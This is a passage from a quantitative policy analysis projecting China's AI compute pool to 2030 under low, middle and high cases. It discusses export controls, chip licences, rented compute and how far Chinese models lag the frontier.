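| | High | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Smuggled | Low | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | High | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Licensed | Low and middle | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
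| | High | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Retired, share of opening stock | All | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the low case, Chinese chipmakers have only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) after 2026. Output falls by almost half in 2027 because the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone and new memory lines replace only part of it. CXMT's planned capacity would supply about 3.5 times as many memory wafers for 2027's chips as for 2026's, enough for roughly 0.4 million H100e at Huawei and just under 0.6 million nationally. Memory makers stop expanding at the end of 2028. The low case is strict because it assumes Huawei stops making chips with slower memory, which supply almost half of its compute in 2026.

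The middle case keeps those chips in production. It puts Huawei's output at 1.4 million H100e in 2028 and 7.5 million in 2030, the midpoint of what a tenfold expansion of CXMT's HBM lines would allow. Other Chinese companies supply a fifth of the national total. Epoch AI derives the tenfold expansion by assuming that CXMT triples its total memory capacity and raises the share used for HBM from 9% in 2026 to more than 30% in 2030. Epoch AI's published estimates skip 2027 and 2029, so the middle and high cases assume steady growth between the years on either side.

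In the high case, Huawei makes 15 million H100e in 2030, the midpoint of Epoch AI's optimistic range. That range depends on the Ascend 980 being eight times as fast as the Ascend 950, so the supply of silicon could limit production. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next manufacturing process to fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the extra speed would have to come from more silicon per chip. The 950 has two dies, and if speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, each 980 would need about thirteen of the same size. Huawei would then need about 100,000 wafers a month at the illustrative yields used earlier for the 950. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's most advanced lines to process 80,000 a month in 2027, for all customers. Better designs and yields would reduce the need, and SemiAnalysis considers its own yield assumptions conservative, but the high case still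 requires several difficult things to go right at once.

Licensed sales of 0.9 million chips a year match what the US Commerce Department had approved by May 2026. They also fit the reported limits on individual buyers, since James puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company and Reuters counts ten approved companies.

The 5% retirement rate is a guess. The starting stock may also be slightly too high, because ChinaTalk's count includes burnt-out chips.

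### The pool to 2030

The results are again in millions of H100e, with rented compute kept separate.

| End of year | Inside China, low | Middle | High | Rented abroad, low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 2028 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 7 |
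| 2029 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 18.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 2030 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 44 |

Without retirements, the stock inside China would reach 11.8 million H100e in 2030 in the low case, 22.7 million in the middle case and 40.2 million in the high case.

The stock almost doubles in 2026, when Huawei uses up its foreign memory and smuggling is near its peak, and then grows more slowly until Chinese memory is available in quantity. In the middle case, 44% of the compute China holds at the end of 2030 comes from chips made that year, so a delay would shrink the stock considerably. If production stayed at its 2028 level for another year and the later increases all came a year late, the stock in 2030 would be about 14 million H100e instead of 21 million.

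CFR describes Chinese production as growing linearly while demand for compute grows exponentially. That is a fair description of the middle case up to 2028, but from 2028 to 2030 production more than doubles each year.

The range for rented compute is even wider. The low case assumes that the November 2026 rule on remote access works, and the middle case assumes that Chinese companies keep roughly what they rent now. In the high case, rented compute reaches the 2.8 million H100e that the Institute for Progress forecast for the end of 2027, then grows with the world's supply. Chinese companies would rent only 2% of the world's compute, yet by 2030 they would have more compute abroad than at home. The rule on remote access could therefore matter more than anything the United States does about smuggling.

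### Break-even growth and the size of the gap

The break-even rate in the table is the pool's average growth rate. The last three columns show how far the ratio of the pool to the frontier would fall by the end of 2030, as a fraction of its value at the start of 2026.

| Case | Break-even growth | Frontier 5× a year | Frontier 4× a year | Frontier 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.43× | 1/530 | 1/174 | 1/17 |
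| Middle | 1.64× | 1/265 | 1/87 | 1/8 |
| High | 1.84× | 1/148 | 1/48 | 1/5 |

The pool falls further behind frontier training compute in all nine combinations. Its fastest annual growth, in 2030 in the high case, is only 2.1-fold. Adding rentals does not reverse this: with the high figures for both the pool and rentals, China's total would grow from 2.8 million to 82 million H100e, or just under twofold a year.

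To keep up with a frontier growing 2.5-fold a year, China would need 176 million H100e on its own territory by the end of 2030, more than four times the high case. At fourfold growth it would need 1.8 billion, more than 80% of all the AI compute the world will have bought by then if chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

Frontier training compute is unlikely to grow at one steady rate, because leading labs' compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply only while their share of that supply is rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year before November 2026. If frontier training compute grew fourfold a year through 2028 and 2.5-fold in each of 2029 and 2030, it would increase 400-fold over the five years, and the ratio of the middle-case pool to the frontier would fall to 1/34 of its starting value.

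The gap would stop widening only if frontier growth fell below about 1.4- to 1.8-fold a year. This could happen if spending on chips levelled off, since better price-performance alone would then raise the compute sold about 1.5-fold a year. The largest training run may already be growing this slowly, since Nesov's guess about Anthropic's postponed run implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year since Grok 4. At that rate, the middle-case pool would almost keep pace, and the high-case pool would narrow the gap.

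An agreement among American labs to slow down could have the same effect. Kaplan and OpenAI's Pachocki discuss a limit based on pretraining loss, which does not depend on reinforcement learning. Labs that reached the limit could therefore keep adding compute to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and growth in total training compute might slow much less than the limit suggests. The break-even rates could guide the design of a limit on compute itself. Even if American labs limited compute growth to a doubling each year, they would still pull away from the pool inside China in all three cases.

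### When one run needs more chips than China has

The ratio alone does not show when China would be unable to match a frontier run. For that, the pool has to be compared with the number of chips in one run. A run of Grok 4's size takes about 167,000 H100s for 100 days at 35% utilisation. If frontier training compute grows from that level at the start of 2026, the largest run needs the following numbers of chips, in millions of H100e:

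| End of year | 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2027 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 2028 | 21 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 2029 | 104 | 43 | 6.5 |
| 2030 | 522 | 171 | 16 |

On each path, a single training run eventually needs more chips than China has in total. The next table shows when this happens under several versions of the comparison. The rows with a smaller frontier start from 10²⁶ operations instead of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

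| What the run is compared with | 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, low case | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Whole pool, middle case | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 | After 2030 |
| Whole pool, high case | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 | After 2030 |
| Whole pool, middle case, smaller frontier | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | After 2030 |
| 10% of the middle-case pool | Early 2026 | Early 2026 | Early 2026 |
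| 10% of the middle-case pool, smaller frontier | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 | Late 2029 |
| 3% of the middle-case pool, smaller frontier | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 |

The date depends much more on the frontier's growth rate than on the size of the pool. With fourfold frontier growth, moving from the low case to the high case delays the date by about six months, even though the high-case pool is almost twice as large by then. Slowing frontier growth from fourfold to 2.5-fold delays it by about two years in the low case and by more than two years in the other cases.

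No country can put all its chips into one run, so it is more realistic to compare the share that one run could use. In the central estimate, that share was 3% of the pool, or 54,000 H100e at the start of 2026. A run of Grok 4's size already needed three times that. China could match the largest American runs only by gathering about a tenth of its chips, and on all three growth paths even a tenth stopped being enough within the first few months of 2026.

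Huawei's campus at Horinger is a useful test of the 3% figure. The compute that Epoch AI expects there would be 3% of the projected stock at the end of December 2026 and slightly under 3% in February 2028. One report suggests that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings, though this plan is unconfirmed. If each building held as much compute as the one due in 2028, the campus would have about 1.9 million H100e, or 9% of the middle-case pool in 2030.

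American construction plans also help show which growth path is realistic for the next two years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. That would be enough for the largest run on the fourfold path, but not on the fivefold one. Hyperion alone would have 70% as much compute as all of China in the middle case, and 88% in the low case.

These dates assume that training runs last 100 days and that Chinese chips run at their full rated speed. A developer could train for longer. A run of 8.6 months, the economic limit on Epoch AI's central estimates, needs only 38% as many chips as a 100-day run and would delay the date for the middle case by about a year at fourfold growth. Chinese chips may also fall short of their rated speed. Cunningham's estimates imply that an Ascend 910C does only a third to two fifths of the training work expected from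 its rating. If the whole pool performed this poorly, the date would come about a year earlier.

### What licences would change

The middle case includes no licensed sales after 2026. The table, in millions of H100e, compares it with two alternatives. In one, China receives 0.9 million H200s every year from 2027. In the other, it receives three million in 2027 and none afterwards.

| End of year | No licences | 0.9 million a year | 3 million in 2027 |
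|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| 2028 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 2029 | 11.8 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| 2030 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| Break-even growth from 2026 | 1.64× | 1.69× | 1.68× |

Three million H200s would raise the stock inside China by 56% in 2027, but by only 12% in 2030. By then Chinese factories would be making three times as much compute a year as those H200s provide. The timing matters because supply is weakest in 2027 and 2028, after the foreign memory has run out. If the three million had arrived in 2026, as CFR's scenario assumed, China would have ended that year with 6.4 million H100e instead of 3.5 million.

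A single large delivery also lowers the later growth rate, because the same yearly additions then join a larger stock. From the end of 2027 to the end of 2030, the pool would grow 1.4-fold a year with the three million chips and 1.6-fold without them. Licences have to increase every year to raise the long-run growth rate by much. They do increase in CFR's full scenario, which adds another 4.5 million H200s in 2027. Adding all 7.5 million to the middle case would give China about 27 million H100e in 2030 and raise the break-even rate to 1.72-fold.

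The three million chips would give China a few more months before one frontier training run needs more chips than the country has. With fourfold growth, that date would move from August 2028 to December 2028. All these figures are upper estimates, because some buyers would otherwise have bought smuggled chips.

Licences could have a much larger effect on the compute available to one developer. CFR points out that three million H200s split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would give each company 750,000. The usable share of the middle-case pool at the end of 2027 is about 160,000 H100e, mostly in slower chips with weaker software. One buyer could therefore have more than four times as much compute as China could otherwise gather for a single run. This is a stronger argument against large licensed sales than their effect on the national total, and it suggests that caps on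 individual buyers matter more than the total number of chips sold.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how changing each input of the middle case, one at a time, affects the pool at the end of 2030.

| Input | Values tried | Pool in 2030, million H100e | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute, if counted | 0.3–44 million in 2030 | 21.5–65 | 3.0 |
| Chinese production | Low path to high path | 11.7–33.3 | 2.8 |
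| Licensed sales | 0–0.9 million a year | 21.2–24.5 | 1.2 |
| Retirement rate | 10%–0% | 19.9–22.7 | 1.1 |
| Smuggling | 0.3–1 million a year | 20.1–22.7 | 1.1 |
| Starting stock | 1.1–3.0 million | 20.6–22.1 | 1.1 |

Assumptions about the frontier affect the comparison more than any of these. The largest training run in 2030 would be 32 times as large with fivefold yearly growth as with 2.5-fold growth. Using Grok 4 rather than Anthropic's smaller models as the starting point at the beginning of 2026 adds a further factor of five.

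Smuggling ranks surprisingly low, given how uncertain it is and how much it contributes in 2026. This is because the middle and high cases assume that Chinese production grows fast after 2028, which makes any steady flow relatively small by 2030. Smuggling matters more if that growth doesn't happen. In the low case, smuggled chips supply a third of the compute that China acquires in 2027.

Better data on the starting stock would narrow the range for 2030 only slightly, but it would change the estimated growth rate. The same later flows would give growth of 1.8-fold a year if China had only 1.1 million H100e at the start of 2026, and 1.5-fold if it had 3 million.

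The evidence to watch on Chinese production is CXMT's expansion and the specifications of the Ascend 980. On rented compute, it is the number of licences BIS grants to foreign data centres with Chinese customers. That number should become clearer after the grace period ends in February 2027.

### China's target and other outlooks

The Chinese government aims to raise intelligent computing power to 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set this target in a five-year plan for the communications industry, published on 7 September 2026, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). The plan gives a 2025 total of 1,590 exaFLOPS, so the target implies growth of 1.44-fold a year.

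The plan does not state the number format for its compute figures. If they are 16-bit figures, like the official totals for earlier dates, the target of 9,800 exaFLOPS is about 9.9 million H100e. That is slightly below the low case and implies almost the same growth rate. If they are 8-bit figures, the target is only about 5 million H100e.

The official total is rising faster than the plan requires. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the total for the end of March, 292 exaFLOPS more than three months earlier. If the total counts 16-bit operations, China added about 0.3 million H100e that quarter, an annual rate of 1.2 million. This matches the projection for 2026, which is 1.1 million from Chinese production plus a small number of licensed chips, and is consistent with official totals leaving out smuggled hardware. By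 the time the ministry published its plan, the total had reached 2,185 exaFLOPS.

Earlier forecasts for China have proved too low. The official total for the end of 2025 was 50% higher than IDC had expected. By September 2026, the total had reached 79% of IDC's 2028 forecast of 2,782 exaFLOPS, which Tao reported in November 2025. The ministry's target may also prove too low.

The plan, however, sets investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) for 2026 to 2030, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five years, and this has to pay for mobile and fibre networks too. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, or about $13,600 per H100e. At that price, the Chinese chips would cost about $240 billion over the five years in the middle case and about $410 billion in the high case, before any spending on buildings or power. Chip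 prices per unit of compute should fall, but the high case probably needs more money than the plan provides.

The ministry also wants to concentrate compute. Its plan calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 AI cards or more, and for greater efforts to make software work with Chinese chips. A cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950DTs would provide about 50,000 H100e. The same number of the Ascend 980s that Epoch AI assumes would provide 400,000 H100e, or about 2% of the middle-case pool in 2030.

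The Institute for Progress's totals imply 6 million H100e inside China at the end of 2027, between the 5.3 million of the middle case and the 6.8 million of the high one. Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 are harder to reconcile with this projection. With strict enforcement and slow Chinese expansion, it expects the United States to have 17 times as much compute as China. If China had the middle-case pool, the United States would then have about 360 million H100e, which implies American growth of only 1.9-fold a year from the end of 2025. At the world's present rate of expansion, the American total would be more than four times larger. Rhodium must therefore be assuming either slower American growth or much more Chinese production.

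### Could China overtake after 2030?

Some forecasters accept that China will fall further behind this decade but think it could overtake the United States in the next. They expect China to have its own extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines by then, and American data centres to run short of electricity while Chinese ones do not.

A shortage of electricity could well end 2.5-fold annual growth in sales of AI compute before 2030. If that growth continued, the world would have bought 2.2 billion H100e by the end of 2030. At the power use of Colossus 2, this compute would draw roughly 1,900 gigawatts, more than all the power stations in the United States can generate. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much computing per megawatt as Blackwell, and at that ratio the same compute would draw about 350 gigawatts. Even this would take an enormous building programme.

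But Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, and Epoch AI's figures for the building due to open there in February 2028 imply more than 3.5. A Chinese data centre would need about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 to provide the same compute today, and the gap will grow if Rubin performs as Nvidia claims. China can offset some of this disadvantage by building power plants quickly, but this does not relieve its shortage of chips.

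New lithography would improve China's chip production, though probably not before 2031. Closing SMIC's twofold gap with TSMC in transistor density would double the computing power of a die of a given size, and the simpler process would improve yields. China would still depend on its own memory makers for more HBM.

Huawei may be able to get around the lithography problem by stacking dies. But Epoch AI thinks the company's density goal for 2031 will require three or more layers, and US export controls cover some of the tools needed for good yields and taller stacks.

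China is unlikely to close the 2030 gap quickly. If the United States keeps its 72% share of the world's AI compute, it will have about 1.6 billion H100e at the end of 2030, about 75 times the middle-case pool. Even if China's stock then doubled every year while the American stock grew 1.5-fold every year, China would not catch up until about 2045.

The pool would catch up earlier only if American growth slowed much more sharply. If a power shortage stopped that growth at the end of 2028, the United States would stay at about 250 million H100e. The middle-case pool would be one twelfth of that at the end of 2030 and, if it doubled every year, would catch up in 2034. Overtaking soon after 2030 therefore depends more on American construction almost stopping for several years than on Chinese lithography.

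## What a pool that falls behind can still train

If current trends hold, a developer with a tenth of the leading lab's compute can still build models about as good as the leader's were eight months earlier, because better algorithms and data keep lowering the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. By one estimate, the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, so a result that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next.

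China's pool therefore becomes more useful even without new chips. In the middle case of the projection, the stock of chips inside China grows 1.64-fold a year. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, the training that stock could support grows almost tenfold a year. American labs benefit from the same efficiency gains and add chips faster, so China still falls behind, but by much less in ability than in compute.

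### How fast training gets cheaper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve it. But enough models were tested on several benchmarks that the paper can link the benchmarks and compare models from different years.

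They then estimated how much ability extra compute buys when the algorithms and data stay the same. For this they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with small and large versions trained by the same recipe, and fitted the line

ability = s × ln(training compute) + b

The slope s averaged 0.168. The term b, which measures the quality of the algorithms and data, rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. A developer could therefore reach the same ability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

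The slope comes from only twelve models, so the result is very uncertain. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models and assumed that better algorithms save the same fraction of compute in small and large runs.

Some other estimates are lower and some are higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a gain of about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and attributes much of the gain to better data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold and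 projects about 20-fold over the following year.

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it tracks the models that reach a known level of ability with the least compute so far, and includes savings from the later stages of training. This makes it closer to what a developer catching up can achieve, but models tuned for particular benchmarks can also distort it more. Sixfold is a reasonable central value, with threefold and twentyfold as alternatives.

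A smaller pool may gain less from better algorithms than the leaders do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. But these runs were tiny by current standards, and Chinese and American developers all use Transformers now. A Chinese lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably loses only a small part of the gain.

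### From a compute gap to a delay

Suppose that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. Together they have the same effect as 30-fold growth in compute. A developer with the same algorithms and one tenth of the compute is then as far along as the leader was when the leader had one tenth of its present effective compute. In general, for a k-fold shortfall and a combined yearly growth factor g,

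delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

A tenfold gap lasts ln 10 ÷ ln 30 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. It lasts longer when progress is slower, as the table shows.

| Frontier compute growth | Efficiency 3× a year | Efficiency 6× a year | Efficiency 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 2.5× a year | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| 1.5× a year | 18 | 13 | 8 |

In the formula, delay is proportional to the logarithm of the compute gap, so a hundredfold gap causes only twice the delay of a tenfold one. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute scores about 0.77 points lower on the ability scale that Ho and colleagues built, which is roughly three quarters of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

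The same holds if the gap keeps widening. In the middle case, if frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, the ratio of the pool to the frontier falls to 1/87 of its starting value by the end of 2030. This adds about 17 months to the delay, or a little over three months per year. A Chinese developer could recover four to five of those months, though only once, by raising the share of the country's chips used in one run from 3% to 10%.

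The formula also assumes that everyone learns of new methods at the same time. If a Chinese lab learned of them six months late, a tenfold compute gap would cause a delay of 11 months instead of eight.

### How far behind the models are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models that users can reach only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a rough guide to China's.

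*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published it on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows every day until the next release.

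Epoch AI has a general index of its own, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version limited to cybersecurity. Two government bodies also run tests: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by CAISI (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute, in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

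| Models and period | Ability | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 | Barry |
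| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 | UK AISI |

Comparing these lags with the formula requires the compute gap between individual labs, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts at around tenfold. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A tenfold gap implies a lag of eight months, which is at the upper end of most of the measurements. A lag of 93 days would correspond to a gap of only 2.4-fold, and a lag of six and a half months to a gap of about sixfold.

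DeepSeek's R1 also did better than its compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, about half the delay the formula gives.

The lags show no clear trend either. In cybersecurity, UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for the models it tested in 2026. On general benchmarks, the average lag for open-weight models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

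### Why the measured lags may be too short

A developer can copy from a leading model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Epoch AI judges that this could cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the cut were fivefold, a tenfold compute gap would in effect be twofold, and the delay would shrink to about two and a half months, close to Raschka's figure.

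Developers have transferred much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models using only about 4 billion tokens of data. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them. But smaller models gain less of the original's ability. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

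Copying may also explain why some Chinese models do worse in cybersecurity than in general tests, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave models 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Public versions of the American models have safeguards against such work, so rivals have less to copy. But GLM-5.2 is an exception. CAISI found that it matched a model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, so it was less far behind in cybersecurity than overall.

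**Published methods.** After OpenAI showed with o1 that models could learn to reason at length before answering, several other labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. American labs can use published Chinese methods just as freely, so publication also helps the leaders. A lab that learns of a new method must still complete a training run before it benefits, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

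Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview only to selected users. Chinese labs have unreleased models too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights up to 11 days later, so measuring from the publication of weights slightly overstates how far behind a Chinese developer is.

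On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, included some that are not public, and put the lag at eight months. *How far behind are open models?* also finds a longer lag on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally train on them. Six months or somewhat more is therefore a better estimate of the lag in general ability than three months.

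### Experiments, users and agents

Even if Chinese labs stay within a year of the leaders, they have far less compute for everything besides their best model. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a RAND commentary by Lennart Heim, compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or supply a large market. Heim argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run.

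Heim also expected China to match American models during 2025, but on Epoch AI's index the gap never fell below four months. Heim's main argument doesn't depend on parity, though. Heim estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as much total compute as China, and points out that the number of "AI employees" a country can deploy depends directly on its compute.

A tenfold shortfall in compute puts a country about eight months behind in model ability, but the country can also run only a tenth as many copies of a given model at once. By the end of 2030, the United States could have about 75 times as much compute as the middle-case pool. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, that gap would mean a delay of about 19 months if both countries used the same share of their chips for their largest runs. The United States could also run 75 times as many agents.

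Newer evidence supports Heim on experiments. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu, like OpenAI, spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying methods were enough, MiniMax and Zhipu could skip most of those experiments. Labs with more compute can test more ideas and run more copies of their best models as researchers. Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter much more within a few years. It could widen the gap in ability even if the compute gap stayed the same, because the leaders' algorithms would improve faster than others'.

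The lead in deployment may be growing faster than chip totals suggest. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The likely reason is that the newest chips have improved more at running agents than at plain arithmetic. China can't legally import most of these chips.

Open weights ease this shortage for some purposes. Anyone can run open-weight models on their own hardware, so a Chinese lab can reach foreign users without supplying the chips. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in July 2026. OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, though, because most people who use Claude don't go through it. Foreign users'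 chips don't help a Chinese lab that wants to run thousands of agents on its own research.

### Fixed thresholds and moving frontiers

The value of a chip-based rule depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. Some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Once somebody not covered by the rule has such a model, the danger exists however far ahead the leaders are. Other dangers depend on who is ahead, for example when defenders need better models than attackers to find software flaws first.

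Against a fixed threshold, the rule buys time. The leaders' later progress doesn't move the threshold, so the time until the pool reaches it is

time in years = ln k ÷ ln(pool growth × efficiency growth)

A pool that starts tenfold behind would need about 12 months to reach the leader's present level if it grew 1.64-fold a year and efficiency improved sixfold a year. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. A Chinese lab could match the level the leader had reached less than nine months earlier and still need a year to reach the leader's present level. Stronger controls that halved the pool would add three and a half months to the wait, or about five if efficiency improved only threefold a year.

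The pool is already large enough to reach some thresholds. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less compute to train than 33,000 H100s provide in 100 days. At the end of 2026, 3% of the compute inside China is about 105,000 H100e. Even if those chips did only a third of the training work their ratings suggest, they could complete such a run in 100 days. A Chinese developer might still lack the methods, data or experiments to match Claude.

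A higher threshold would take longer to reach. If a dangerous ability first required 5 × 10²⁷ operations at the end of 2026, 3% of the middle-case pool would be enough by spring 2028 with sixfold efficiency gains, or by late 2028 with threefold gains. Poor performance from Chinese chips would delay the spring 2028 date by about six months.

Cybersecurity already offers an example of how such time can be used. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and initially limited access to trusted defenders. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, about five months after the announcement, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities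 and safeguards that attackers could easily bypass.

After that, the size of China's pool mattered little for this danger. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An attacker in any country needs only a few chips to do this.

While the frontier keeps advancing, a chip-based rule can preserve a lead for as long as the compute gap lasts. If effective compute grew 30-fold a year, a constant tenfold gap would keep the leaders about eight months ahead, unless copying eroded the lead.

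If the leaders agreed to stop at a certain level of ability, everyone else would have a fixed target. On the figures above, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would reach it in about a year. It might take longer, because followers get many of their efficiency gains from the leaders. If efficiency improved only twofold a year during the pause, the same developer would need almost two years.
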